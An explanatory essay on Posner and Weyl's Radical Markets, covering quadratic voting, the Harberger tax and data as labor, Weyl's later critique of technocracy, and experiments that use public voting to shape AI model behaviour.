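# Radical Markets and AI: quadratic voting, the Harberger tax and data as labor

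## The book, its critics and Weyl's later view

*Radical Markets* (2018) is a book by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Glen Weyl, an economist then at Microsoft. They propose new rules for property, voting, migration, investment and the digital economy. Most of the rules come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested people produce a chosen collective result. In an auction, the standard example, a seller who doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder can still sell it to the one who values it most, as long as the rules give bidders a reason to reveal what they would pay.

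Three of the proposals bear on AI. Quadratic voting could be used to ask the public what values AI systems should follow, and the Harberger tax could be used to share the wealth those systems create. Data as labor would give the people who produce training data a claim on the income it earns. All three use the same economic method, and within three years of the book's publication Weyl had turned against much of that method.

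### Diagnosis and proposals

Posner and Weyl blame rising inequality and slowing growth in rich countries on market power, the ability of a company or a person to move prices in their own favour. In his review *Why Markets?* (2019), Hanoch Dagan, a legal theorist at Tel-Aviv University, summarises their view that competitive markets are the best way to organise a society, but that the most important markets today are either monopolised or missing.

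Posner and Weyl's main example of monopoly is property. Most assets are unique, so someone who owns land in the path of a new railway can refuse to sell, or demand far more than it is worth to her, and so keep the land from its most productive use. Their main example of a missing market is politics. Voters can express only yes, no or indifference, so a majority that barely cares can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. The digital economy also lacks a market for data, because companies such as Facebook and Google collect the data people produce without paying for it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market*, Posner and Weyl think that paying for data would create jobs as AI displaces others.

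Their remedy for property is the Harberger tax, which they call the common ownership self-assessed tax (COST). Owners set a price for each thing they own, pay a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. For politics they propose quadratic voting, which gives each person an equal budget of "voice credits" to spend across many questions. Each further vote on the same question takes more credits than the last, so people can concentrate their influence on what matters to them, but only by giving up influence elsewhere. Data as labor is the view that people who produce data are doing work and should be paid for it. Since a single user has little leverage over a platform, users would bargain through unions. The book also contains a scheme for ordinary citizens to sponsor migrant workers and an antitrust rule to stop large investment funds from owning stakes in competing firms.

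Posner did not want governments to impose any of this at once. "We're radicals, not revolutionaries," he told the law school, and he suggested starting in narrow areas such as opinion polls, condominium votes on roof repairs, grazing rights and the broadcast spectrum.

In the epilogue, "After Markets?", Posner and Weyl give their deeper reason for trusting markets, which they take from the economist Ludwig von Mises. He argued that a central planner cannot allocate resources well, because that would require working out everyone's wants and every possible use of every good. A market spreads this calculation over millions of people, and in Dagan's account Posner and Weyl liken it to "a giant computer" made of smaller ones. On this argument, better machines could erode the advantage of markets over planning. The reviewer for the magazine America reported that Posner and Weyl expect their markets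 to become steadily more automated, with AI curating them for participants.

### Narrow tools, general problems

The economist David Levine thought the book careless overall. In a review essay for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl* (2020), he found the plan against overlapping ownership by investment funds "reasonably well thought out". He wrote that most of the rest takes mechanisms that economists designed for a narrow purpose and applies them to "real or imagined problems that they are ill-suited to solve".

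His reason is that good rules depend on details. Selling oil leases differs from selling radio spectrum, a market with many buyers and sellers behaves differently from one with few, and the buyer, the seller or both may hold private information. Levine takes his example of good practice from medicine. Economists who had built an algorithm to assign new doctors to hospitals later studied the problem of matching kidney donors with patients and designed a new algorithm for it. Alvin Roth, who shared a Nobel prize for work of this kind, reprinted the passage on his blog as *David Levine on market design* (2020) and presented it as an attempt to tell real market design from imitations.

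Levine's objection is strongest where Posner and Weyl are most general, as when they propose one tax for nearly every kind of possession. It is weaker against a trial on grazing rights, since a trial is one way to learn the details he cares about. But if he is right, success in one setting is weak evidence for success in another, and nobody can apply a condominium board's voting rule to the values of an AI system without redesigning much of it.

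Weyl read Levine's review as an example of what was wrong with his own profession. Levine had circulated it in May 2019 as a working paper, *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl* (2019). Weyl published *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019) that August, and later said that if the essay was a direct response to anything, it was a response to Levine. He defines technocracy as leaving most policy to experts who use formal methods to "optimize" social outcomes.

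Weyl argues that any formal model leaves things out, because a model as rich as the world would simplify nothing. He adds that the people who build models are a small and unrepresentative group, so they tend to miss whatever does not touch their own lives. In his view, members of the public know some of what is missing, but they can report it only in the forms that designers have provided, such as votes, prices and survey answers. Designers communicate with one another by writing papers and arguing in seminars instead, which Weyl takes as an implicit admission that the official channels convey too little.

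One of Weyl's examples is the Soviet grain seizures that starved Ukraine, where Stalin's circle punished people who brought warnings. Historians dispute his view that the Soviet leadership did not intend the deaths. Another is Brasília, a capital that its architect designed to impress from above. The cases from Weyl's own field are stronger evidence against Levine. The textbook theory behind many auctions assumes that bidders know exactly what an item is worth to them and do not coordinate. Weyl says that these assumptions failed in spectrum auctions, and that insiders who understood the rules well enough to game them made money.

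Weyl wants designers to give up some optimality for fidelity and legibility. Fidelity is how much of the real situation a rule takes into account. Legibility is how well people outside the profession can understand the rule, and therefore criticise it or put it to new uses. He made the same demand of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that are good for people. He compares asking how to make a very powerful AI friendly to asking how to align a genius dictator. He would rather build institutions that keep any small group or machine from holding that much power, and make the goals and likely failures of AI systems plain to the people who deal with them. Weyl runs these two aims together, but they are separate, because people can understand a dictator's goals without having any limit on his power.

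### Value that people create together

Weyl counted much of *Radical Markets* among the technocratic work he was criticising, but he first defended its assumptions. Dagan had objected that Posner and Weyl base the case for markets on total welfare rather than personal autonomy. In *A Crossroads, Not an Island* (2020), Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, then a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, replied that economists often begin from assumptions they know to be false, such as indifference to risk, because they could not derive new ideas without them. They added that economists can guard against error by not optimising too hard for these false assumptions. They wrote that the book's policies are simple and close to optimal under many different assumptions, though none is optimal even under the book's own. They conceded that the chapters on migration and data are too individualistic.

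By December 2020 Weyl had decided that one of the false assumptions, quasi-linear utility, did real damage, as he argued in *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (2020). Under this assumption, each person cares only about the decision and their own money or credits, and not about what others hold. In symbols, person i's utility is u_i = v_i(x) + m_i, where x is the decision, v_i(x) is what that decision is worth to her in money, and m_i is the money she has left. The formula is convenient because payments within the group cancel out when the designer adds up everyone's utility. The best decision is then the one with the largest total of v_i(x), whoever pays, and the designer can use payments solely to make people reveal their values.

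Yet Posner and Weyl had written the book about cases where the formula fails. Their subject was increasing returns, which occur when a group achieves more than its members could separately. People in such a group have a stake in one another's resources. Each member of a couple benefits almost as much from money the other receives as from their own, and colleagues and neighbours have weaker ties of the same kind. Weyl argues that quasi-linear utility holds only when all participants are at an equal social distance from one another and from whoever collects the payments.

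He illustrates this with an auction for a work of art. The bidders are two collectors who work in the same New York office, a public gallery in the city to which both donate, and the government of a developing country that wants the work returned. Each collector would be almost as happy to see the other win as to win, because the work would hang in their shared office, and both would be pleased if the gallery got it cheaply. The textbook account leaves out these ties and treats the four as competing on equal terms.

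Suppose the picture is worth 100 to one collector if she buys it and 90 if her colleague does. She would pay up to 100 to beat the foreign government but only 10 to beat her colleague, so her bid depends on whom she is bidding against and no longer measures what the picture is worth to her. If both collectors see this, one can stay out and let the other buy at a lower price. The foreign government can't do the same because it has no ally among the bidders.

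A sound mechanism would therefore have to take account of who is connected to whom, and the designer's main worry would shift from selfishness to favouritism towards one's own group. Weyl finds that all three proposals neglect these connections. Quadratic voting treats a married couple as two unrelated voters, the Harberger tax pays its revenue to individuals although communities create much of the value, and most data concerns several people at once, so no individual can meaningfully own it.

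This objection is stronger than Levine's because it applies even where the designer has studied the details of the market. How much it matters in practice depends on how strong the ties in a given group are, and is still unknown. Weyl knew of no large-scale harm from the uses so far and continued to support experiments. His remedy is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 essay, in which he acknowledged a tension between fidelity and legibility. The added fidelity seems to bring large drawbacks, since a voting rule that adjusts for marriages, workplaces and congregations is harder to explain than one that does not, and somebody has to collect and certify all those ties.

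### Rules or judgment

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought Weyl had given up too much. In January 2021 he answered Weyl's technocracy essay with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He complained that Weyl used "technocracy" to cover several separate disputes, such as experts against popular opinion and planning against gradual growth. He argued that the word doesn't fit even Weyl's own examples, since nobody ran a controlled trial before building Brasília, and that such a loose usage would also cover many successes, such as mass vaccination.

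Alexander was interested in the dispute between mechanism and judgment, or between deciding by a fixed rule and by human discretion. A rule ignores much that a wise person would notice, but he argues that "mechanism is constraining on purpose". Legislators who draw electoral districts by judgment produce contorted shapes that favor their party, while a formula that divides the state into compact polygons leaves them less room to do so. American colleges moved from entrance tests to "holistic" admissions in the 1920s in order to admit fewer Jews. Local consultation on housing in San Francisco mostly produces demands to build nothing. Elections are also a mechanism, because officials only compare two totals and don't have to decide which coalition has the better case.

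These examples rest on the claims that a biased person can tilt a formula only crudely but can tilt a series of individual decisions exactly as he likes, and that people can inspect a formula but not an admissions officer's intuition. Alexander also cites research in which a simple rule for diagnosing psychosis outperformed doctors, and usually did so even when the doctors could consult the rule. Diagnosis has a right answer to check against, though, while much of politics is about which goals to pursue. Alexander did not claim to know whether the result carries over to politics.

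Alexander published Weyl's reply as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*. In it, Weyl first conceded that he knew little about the rationalist community, the circle around Alexander and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that his essay had attacked. He denied being an enemy of mechanisms, since he was "best known as a mechanism designer". He objected to how experts bring rules into use, and said they should have to justify a rule to people who reason differently from them. He also rejected the distinction between mechanism and judgment, arguing that people who call their own way of reasoning a mechanism are claiming that it is uniquely free of bias and that they don't have to explain it to anyone else.

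Replying in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted that he was less familiar with Weyl's other work than he should have been and had read the essay on its own. He withdrew the charge that Weyl relied only on the stock examples, but he did not change his mind about spectrum auctions. As far as he could tell, one group of technocrats had designed an auction and another technocrat, Weyl, had wanted a better one. Alexander had read Weyl's article on the subject fairly closely and still could not judge who was right, so he doubted that a public debate would settle it.

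Other readers in the thread had worked on electoral districts, and their accounts support part of each man's case. One pointed out that people must make political decisions before redistricting software can run, such as whether to count children, non-citizens and prisoners. Another, who said he had written such software for the Florida Senate in 2012, recalled that a law requiring compact districts had badly obstructed partisan legislators, even though nobody thought "compact" was well defined. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a rule can restrain people without being neutral.

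By the end, Weyl and Alexander agreed on a good deal. Both want rules that serve the common good and resist capture by insiders, and Alexander suggested they could agree that "mechanism is potentially good and being stupid about it is potentially bad". They still disagreed about whether the public has to understand a rule before experts use it. Weyl thinks that without such understanding, nobody outside the profession can catch its mistakes. Alexander thinks it is often enough that anyone who wants to inspect the rule can do so.

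### From *Radical Markets* to Plurality

When the website Five Books asked Weyl about *Radical Markets* during the Covid pandemic, he said, "I'm not quite that person anymore." His later programme, Plurality, promotes technology that supports cooperation between different social groups. He set it out in a 2024 book of the same name, written with Audrey Tang and others. As Taiwan's digital minister, Tang had used quadratic voting to score public hackathons.

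*Plurality* keeps the conviction that people can redesign markets and voting as engineers redesign machines, and it keeps quadratic voting in an amended form. It is more critical of markets. *Radical Markets* argued in 2018 that markets were the best way to organise a society and that there were too few real ones. In *Plurality*'s chapter "Social Markets", Weyl and his co-authors write that markets corrode many of the other tools people use to work together, and tend to turn the new forms of cooperation they make possible into exploitative monopolies. They look for kinds of market that would stay open and dynamic while supporting more varied collaboration.

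Weyl's view of the person has also changed. In 2018, Radical Markets treated the voter or owner as an individual with a budget. Before Plurality, Hitzig and Weyl had already begun to describe a person instead as a "crossroads" of the communities they belong to, and Plurality builds on that idea. Weyl's work on technology moved the same way. He told Five Books that he led a team at Microsoft that imagined futures less about AI replacing people and more about adding to human creativity.

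## Quadratic voting and public input into AI values

Weyl never stopped supporting quadratic voting, and researchers have since tried it on questions about how AI models should behave. The argument for quadratic voting depends on the price being squared. Casting v votes on a question costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

### Why the price is a square

Suppose a voter would gain u, measured in credits, if her side won, and believes that each vote she casts raises its chance of winning by p. Then v votes are worth puv to her and cost v². She buys votes until the next one would cost as much as it is worth. An extra vote costs about 2v and is worth pu, so she stops at v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to her stake u, and the side with the larger total stake wins.

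Other pricing rules lack this property. If every vote cost 1 credit, anyone whose pu was above 1 would buy as many votes as she could afford, and everyone else would buy none. If v votes cost v³ credits, the number of votes a person bought would rise only with the square root of u, so strong feelings would count for too little.

Three people vote on a proposal. Two would each gain 1 if it passed, and the third would lose 3. Under one person, one vote, it passes two to one, although the group as a whole is worse off by 1. Under quadratic voting, each supporter buys p/2 votes and the opponent buys 3p/2, where p is how effective each voter thinks a vote is, so the proposal fails by a ratio of three to two. The opponent buys three times as many votes as either supporter and pays nine times as much. These figures assume that p is the same for all three voters. If the supporters thought their votes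 were twice as effective as the opponent thought hers were, they would buy 2p votes between them and win.

Steven Lalley, a statistician at the University of Chicago, and Weyl proved that the share of possible welfare lost to such errors shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. They summarised the work in *Quadratic Voting* (2018). Their proof assumes that voters pay in money and have quasi-linear utility, the assumption Weyl later rejected. It also assumes that each voter's stake is an independent draw from a distribution everyone knows, and that voters don't coordinate.

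Posner and Weyl replaced money with voice credits so that rich voters would have no advantage. Credits are worthless once the voting is over, so a vote measures how much influence on other questions a person will give up for it. If there is only one question, everyone spends all their credits and the result is the same as under majority rule. With 9 credits each, the three people cast three votes each, and the proposal passes by six to three. The opponent wins only if the other two would rather spend credits on other questions. If each of them spends 1 credit on this question and saves 8 for another, her three votes beat their two.

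When people vote with voice credits, a voter's votes on a question show how much it matters to her compared with the rest of the ballot, so someone who cares intensely about every question has no more say than someone with a mild interest in all of them. Lalley and Weyl's theorem is about votes bought with money and does not extend directly to voice credits.

### The Inclusive.AI experiments

Inclusive.AI is a web platform where people discuss how a model should behave and then vote on it. The vote runs through a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that makes decisions using tokens and programs on a blockchain. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people in two rounds for the first experiment in *Inclusive.AI*. They wanted to hear from groups that AI developers rarely consult, so they looked for people with visual impairments and people from the Global South, mainly Bangladesh,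 India and Pakistan.

Participants saw a picture that OpenAI's image model DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". They talked about stereotypes with a chatbot and could join a group discussion. Then they voted on how the model should handle such vague prompts: continue as before, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add flags or tags to the request.

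The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting, and the other two used what the researchers call ranked voting, in which people divide their tokens among the options and every token counts in full. Under each rule, everyone in one group had the same number of tokens, while in the other group a fifth of the people held four fifths of the tokens, as early adopters might.

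Quadratic voting should reduce that inequality. Suppose that 5 people in a group of 25 hold 16 tokens each and the other 20 hold one each. If every token is a vote, the five control 80 percent of the total. Under quadratic voting, 16 tokens become 4 votes if they all go to a single option. If everyone uses their tokens this way, the five cast 20 votes in total, as do the other 20 people.

Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), applied the same four-way design to political video. They first interviewed ten journalists and media specialists, who found an AI summary of a presidential debate accurate but thought it missed the personal attacks and antagonism. The researchers then recruited 114 US internet users who already used generative AI. They read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with each other,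 and had 48 hours to vote. They could vote to keep the model, ask it for more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

The table gives the average share of tokens that participants put on some of the options. The figures for the image experiment cover the 102 people in its first round.

| Voting rule and token split | Images: track preferences | Images: use additional user information | Video: more specific facts | Video: analyse emotions |
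|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 32% | 16% | 43% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 34% | 15% | 33% | 31% |
| Ranked, equal | 32% | 25% | 39% | 29% |
| Ranked, 20/80 | 30% | 28% | 40% | 24% |

In both experiments, the same option led in all four groups. The clearest difference was in the image experiment, where people using quadratic voting put about 11 points less on additional user information, and flags and tags took second place instead. This effect of the voting rule was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but not when Sharma and colleagues allowed the rule and the token split to interact (p = 0.11). Among blind participants, the token split seemed to matter under ranked voting but hardly at all under quadratic voting, as expected from the arithmetic, though this result fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08).

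Sharma and colleagues nevertheless report that different options won under different rules. This is possible because the averages, unlike a tally, count each person equally. If the winners did differ, the cause was either the way the rules turned tokens into votes or the 81 people in the second round. Their claim about the video experiment is also poorly supported. They write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people far more influence than one person, one vote would have, but no group in the experiment used one person, one vote.

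The researchers also asked participants about the process. In the image experiment, participants rated quadratic voting fairer than ranked voting by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. When tokens were equal, they were also more likely to call it a meaningful way to include their voice. But they rated it lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. With more than twenty such questions, chance alone would produce one or two differences of this kind. In the video experiment, quadratic voting with equal tokens reduced worries about an unexpected outcome the most, yet that group gave the voting process the lowest average score of the four groups, 3.89 out of 5. The group with quadratic voting and unequal tokens gave the highest, 4.17. People seem to like quadratic voting well enough, but these results are too mixed to show that they prefer it.

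Sharma and colleagues report no change to a deployed model after either experiment. One participant in the first experiment had doubted that developers would "do the right thing" when short of time. OpenAI had funded Inclusive.AI as one of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. In *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI said it would run pilots with the teams' prototypes, but did not say that any prototype had altered a model.

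### What AI companies use instead

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a constitution, or list of training principles, for a chatbot. In this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and could add their own. An "agree" vote counted the same however strongly the participant felt. The participants were a representative sample of American crowd workers, according to the essay *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*. Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting constitution and later added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

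OpenAI's main exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), covered more countries and was more indirect. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments to the Model Spec, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

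This method had more effect than Inclusive.AI, since the Model Spec guides the training of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI decided which proposals to accept, and it never asked participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had judged each behaviour in isolation. They could ask for more erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. A budget of voice credits would have forced them to make some trade-offs, because credits spent on one principle are not available for another, but they would not have learned about the risks from it.

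The same study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), did measure how strongly people felt. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, where the sign gave the direction of their preference and the size showed how much they cared. Hitzig had earlier defended *Radical Markets* alongside Weyl, but these ratings had no budget, so nothing stopped someone from exaggerating by giving a 10 to everything she liked. The ratings still helped predict people's preferences. When the team used them to score pairs of new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time.

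Even people associated with quadratic voting have used other tools with AI companies. A speech in the archive of PDIS, the digital innovation office that Tang founded in Taiwan's government, describes an assembly held with OpenAI. The assembly used AllOurIdeas, a tool for ranking competing values such as honesty and harmlessness.

As of December 2026, no AI company is publicly known to use quadratic voting to decide how its models behave. Inclusive.AI is the closest case. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) found no real adoption yet of decentralised governance in general in mainstream AI. Public consultation continues in other forms. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a system for turning public wishes into tests that companies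 can run on their models. Companies may only want public input to help them draft rules, whereas a vote is most useful once the options are settled.

### Four accounts and one square root

The square-root rule that protects small voters also lets one person gain influence by posing as several, which is called a Sybil attack. In one account, 100 credits buy 10 votes. Split evenly over four accounts, they buy 20. If each account receives its own 100 credits, the four can cast 40 votes. Extra allowances would also give an attacker more influence in ranked voting, but splitting a fixed number of tokens would not. Sharma and colleagues list multiple accounts and bots among the weaknesses of Inclusive.AI, and suggest biometric or identity checks and reputation scores. Such checks make it harder to offer anonymity, which some vulnerable participants may need.

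Identity checks also cannot stop collusion between real people. Suppose four voters have 100 credits each and each cares about a different question. Acting alone, each casts 10 votes on her own question. If they agree to spend 25 credits each on every question, each question receives 5 votes from each of them, 20 in total. This doubles the influence of all four and reduces the relative influence of voters who don't collude. Sharma and colleagues concede that it is very hard to suppress a black market in votes.

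Weyl's objection about social ties goes further, because partners or co-workers who care about each other's interests may not need a deal. He asks whether their credits should be added together before taking the square root. If the four voters each put 25 credits on one question, adding the credits first gives them √100 = 10 votes, as if they were one person, while taking each square root separately gives them 20, as if they were strangers.

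In *Plurality*, Weyl and his co-authors reply that the right number of votes often lies in between, and they propose a discount for voters whose interests or affiliations are correlated. As a simple illustration, let c be the correlation between any two of the four accounts, from 0 for strangers to 1 for accounts held by the same person, and give the group √(100 + 300(1 − c)) votes. The 100 is the sum of the four accounts' credits. The 300 comes from multiplying each account's 5 votes by the 5 votes of each of the other three and adding the results. Strangers keep their 20 votes, one person with four accounts gets 10, and a group with a correlation of one half gets about 16. The discount weakens both Sybil attacks and collusion, since it applies whether the four accounts belong to one person or to four allies.

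The difficulty is measuring c. If designers infer it from how people vote, they will penalise people who agree for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues mention an outcry among blind users of the app Be My Eyes when its GPT-4 feature would not describe people in pictures. Blind users who have never met would probably vote the same way because they need the same thing, and the discount would reduce the weight of their votes as though they had conspired. Yet a small group with a strong shared need is the kind of minority that quadratic voting was meant to help. Designers could infer c from social ties instead, which would avoid penalising strangers, but someone would have to record who knows whom, and voters would gain by hiding their friendships.

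### Other voting rules

Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by making it expensive to claim a strong preference. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead look for rules under which the claim has no effect. They call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting what she wants. Under one such rule, people report only which of two responses they prefer for each choice a model will face, and each choice is settled by a vote, for instance by majority. People have no reason to exaggerate because the strength of their preferences isn't counted, and they don't need to share a belief about p.

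Under majority rule, however, minorities with strong preferences lose again. In the example of the three voters, the proposal passes and leaves the group worse off by 1. Random dictatorship, which is also strategyproof, picks one participant by lot and follows her preferences. The opponent then gets her way a third of the time, and the expected loss falls to two thirds. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the average effect of such a lottery if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of measurable features of the responses. They also derive rules that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. These rules would protect the opponent more directly, but they depend on how strongly people say they feel, so people again have a reason to exaggerate. False accounts remain a problem under all of these rules because each one adds a vote or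 another chance of being picked in the lottery.

A good voting rule also cannot make up for a ballot that offers too few choices. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public should have a say throughout the development of an AI system, including the choice of training data, the labels on that data and the goals of training. They connect these decisions to several kinds of voting problem, which fits Levine's view that a mechanism has to suit its setting. Their list begins with whether anyone should build the system at all, whereas Inclusive.AI's voters could only choose between leaving an existing model alone and changing it in one of three ways.

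## The Harberger tax and sharing the wealth AI creates

Even if the public could vote on how AI systems behave, the income from them would go to the people who own the companies, chips and models. The Harberger tax would take a large part of the income from these and all other assets and spend it on the public. The economist Arnold Harberger proposed it in 1965 to help developing countries with weak tax offices raise revenue. In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner and Weyl (2017) proposed also using it to stop owners from holding out for more than their property is worth to them.

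One of their examples is the internet address delta.com. A small company called DeltaComm registered it in 1993 and then heard from confused people trying to buy airline tickets. Delta, the airline, wanted the address but could not agree on a price with DeltaComm, which sold it to a third company, Delta Financial. The airline got it only after a lawsuit, and the process took four years. Under the tax, DeltaComm would have named a price when it registered the address, and the airline could have paid it within a minute.

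### A price pulled two ways

An owner who names a low price pays less yearly tax, but she must sell to anyone who offers that price, which gives her a reason to name a high one. Posner explains in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* that an owner who valued her house at 1 cent to escape the tax would soon lose it.

The tax rate determines where the two pressures balance. Suppose an owner values an asset at 0.6, and one possible buyer will appear this year, who is equally likely to value it at anything between 0 and 1. If the owner names a price p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p. The owner receives p if the asset sells, keeps something worth 0.6 if it doesn't, and pays tp in tax either way, where t is the tax rate. Her expected return is p(1 − p) + 0.6p − tp, which is highest at p = 0.8 − t/2.

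| Tax rate | Price she names | Chance of a sale | Loss from blocked sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.020 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 30% | 0.005 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 40% | 0 |

Without the tax, the owner names a price of 0.8 and turns away buyers who value the asset at between 0.6 and 0.8, even though they value it more than she does. With a 40 percent tax, she names her true value, 0.6. The tax rate then equals the turnover rate, the chance that the asset changes hands in a year. If she asked for slightly more, she would have a 40 percent chance of collecting the extra but would certainly pay 40 percent of it in tax, so she would gain nothing. At a higher tax rate, she would name less than 0.6 and sometimes lose the asset to someone who values it less than she does.

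The last column gives the group's loss when a willing buyer goes away, which is (p − 0.6)²/2. A tax of 20 percent, half the rate at which she would state her true value, removes three quarters of this loss. This is because the first price cuts bring back buyers who value the asset well above 0.6, while later cuts bring back people who value it only slightly more than she does.

### Why 7 percent

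A tax rate equal to the turnover rate would discourage owners from looking after their assets. In Posner and Weyl's example, an owner can spend $75,000 on an improvement that makes her asset worth $100,000 more to her and to any buyer. With a 30 percent tax, she would owe $30,000 more and lose $5,000 by improving it. With a 10 percent tax, she would come out $15,000 ahead. The 10 percent tax would stop only improvements that cost more than $90,000, which create little net value. Posner and Weyl calculate that if turnover is 30 percent, a 10 percent tax brings five ninths of the gain from freer trade that a 30 percent tax would, with one ninth of the harm to investment.

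Weyl and the economist Anthony Zhang estimated that a rate of 2.5 percent would come close to the best compromise for factories, houses and natural resources. That is well below the share of business assets that change hands each year, which is about 7 percent. Yet *Radical Markets* proposes a rate of about 7 percent. In the 2017 article, Posner and Weyl defend the higher rate by arguing that neighbours, workers and voters, as well as owners, affect what an asset is worth. They expect these people to take better care of a country's capital if they receive part of its income.

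That argument is much weaker than the one for 2.5 percent. If the government divides the revenue equally among all Americans, a factory worker receives about one part in 340 million of the tax on her own factory, and that share gives her no reason to treat the machines more carefully.

The difference between the two rates is large because buyers would account for future taxes. When interest rates are 5 percent, an asset that earns a steady $5 a year sells for $100. Under a 7 percent tax it would sell for about $42, since at that price the $5 covers about $2.10 of interest and $2.90 of tax. The public would collect 58 percent of the income, close to the 60 percent that Posner and Weyl give. Under a 2.5 percent tax, it would collect a third.

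In the book, Posner and Weyl estimate that their tax would raise about 20 percent of GDP. Half would replace existing taxes on capital, corporations, property and inheritance and close the federal deficit. The other half would fund an equal social dividend of about $5,300 a year for every resident. One of them told Quartz that about two thirds of wealth would pass from private to common ownership.

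### Homes, collections and price tags

The economist David Henderson, who reviewed Posner and Weyl's book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the property chapter "absolutely horrific". He calculated that he would owe $63,000 a year on his own house at its market value of $900,000. To be safe, he would probably name a price of $1 million and owe $70,000, but he would still have to leave his home of 32 years if anyone paid that much.

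Henderson's calculation leaves out the fall in house prices. By the arithmetic above, his house would sell for about $375,000 and the tax would be about $26,000. The lower price would help someone buying a first home, but Henderson already owns his and would lose more than half its value. Posner and Weyl reply that the government could use the revenue to compensate people like him, or begin with newly created rights, such as broadcasting licences, that nobody has yet paid for.

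Posner and Weyl offer several answers to the insecurity the tax creates for owners. Owners could have a few months to move out, or could reserve possession for a year or two in advance. Family heirlooms would be taxed at a very low rate, and insurers could cover a rise in the tax in return for part of the gain from a sale. They also point out that nearly 40 percent of American families rent and already live with some of this risk. These measures would reduce the insecurity, but someone who never wants to sell can be assured of keeping their property only by naming a very high price and paying tax on it indefinitely.

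The tax also works poorly for things that are worth more together. Posner and Weyl imagine a collector who owns a triptych whose panels are worth $1 million each alone and $10 million as a set. To protect the set, she would have to price each panel at $9 million or more. She would then pay tax on $27 million and deter a buyer willing to pay $11 million for all three. They propose letting her list the triptych as a single item.

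Bundling works when one person owns all the parts. Lee Anne Fennell, a legal scholar, points out that the value of a home also depends on whether a factory replaces the house next door. No owner can bundle her neighbour's house with her own. Today the neighbour can choose whether to sell to a factory, but the tax would take that choice away. Fennell concludes that such links between properties make the tax "unworkable as presently conceived", though she thinks Posner and Weyl have identified a real conflict in ownership, which both encourages and obstructs the efficient use of things.

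Weyl's later amendment addresses part of this problem. In his 2020 essay against market radicalism, he argued that communities should share ownership of assets whose value they help create. A neighbourhood with a stake in all its houses would take into account the factory's effect on the other homes. But it might also refuse every newcomer, which would bring back the holdouts the tax was meant to end.

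Owners would also have to put a price on everything they own. Posner and Weyl expect software to suggest prices, and they note that people already make hard financial decisions, such as how much to save for retirement, with imperfect advice. Small mistakes would cost little. But Rallo (2018), in *Property is only another name for decentralized creation of knowledge*, objects that the tax penalises finding out what an asset is worth. An owner who pays for research and learns that her land holds lithium must either raise her price and pay more tax, or risk losing the land to someone who has guessed that the lithium is there. This matters much more for a new technology whose value nobody knows than for a refrigerator.

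The Harberger tax has had little practical use. Horse racing has long used a related rule, under which an owner enters a horse at a stated price and others may buy it for that amount. The blog post *Intro to Radical Markets* (2018) describes a live use of the tax on ethtrader, a Reddit forum about the cryptocurrency Ethereum, where members could control the banner at the top of the page by paying the tax in forum tokens called Donuts. Nobody's livelihood depended on the banner, so the experiment couldn't test the objections about homes or investment. *Unihedge* (2021) proposes a prediction market that uses the Harberger tax.

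Weyl's academic work has moved towards narrower uses. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) proposes a new kind of government licence for resources such as radio spectrum, fisheries and minerals. It is a compromise between long licences, which encourage investment but keep newcomers out, and short ones, which do the reverse. This is closer to the mechanism Levine had asked for, built for one kind of asset.

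### Plans for AI wealth

None of the prominent plans for sharing AI wealth uses the Harberger tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers many other options. Its headings for data centres, chips, data and AI companies include taxes on electricity, revenue, robotaxis and windfall profits, but no tax on a price the owner names.

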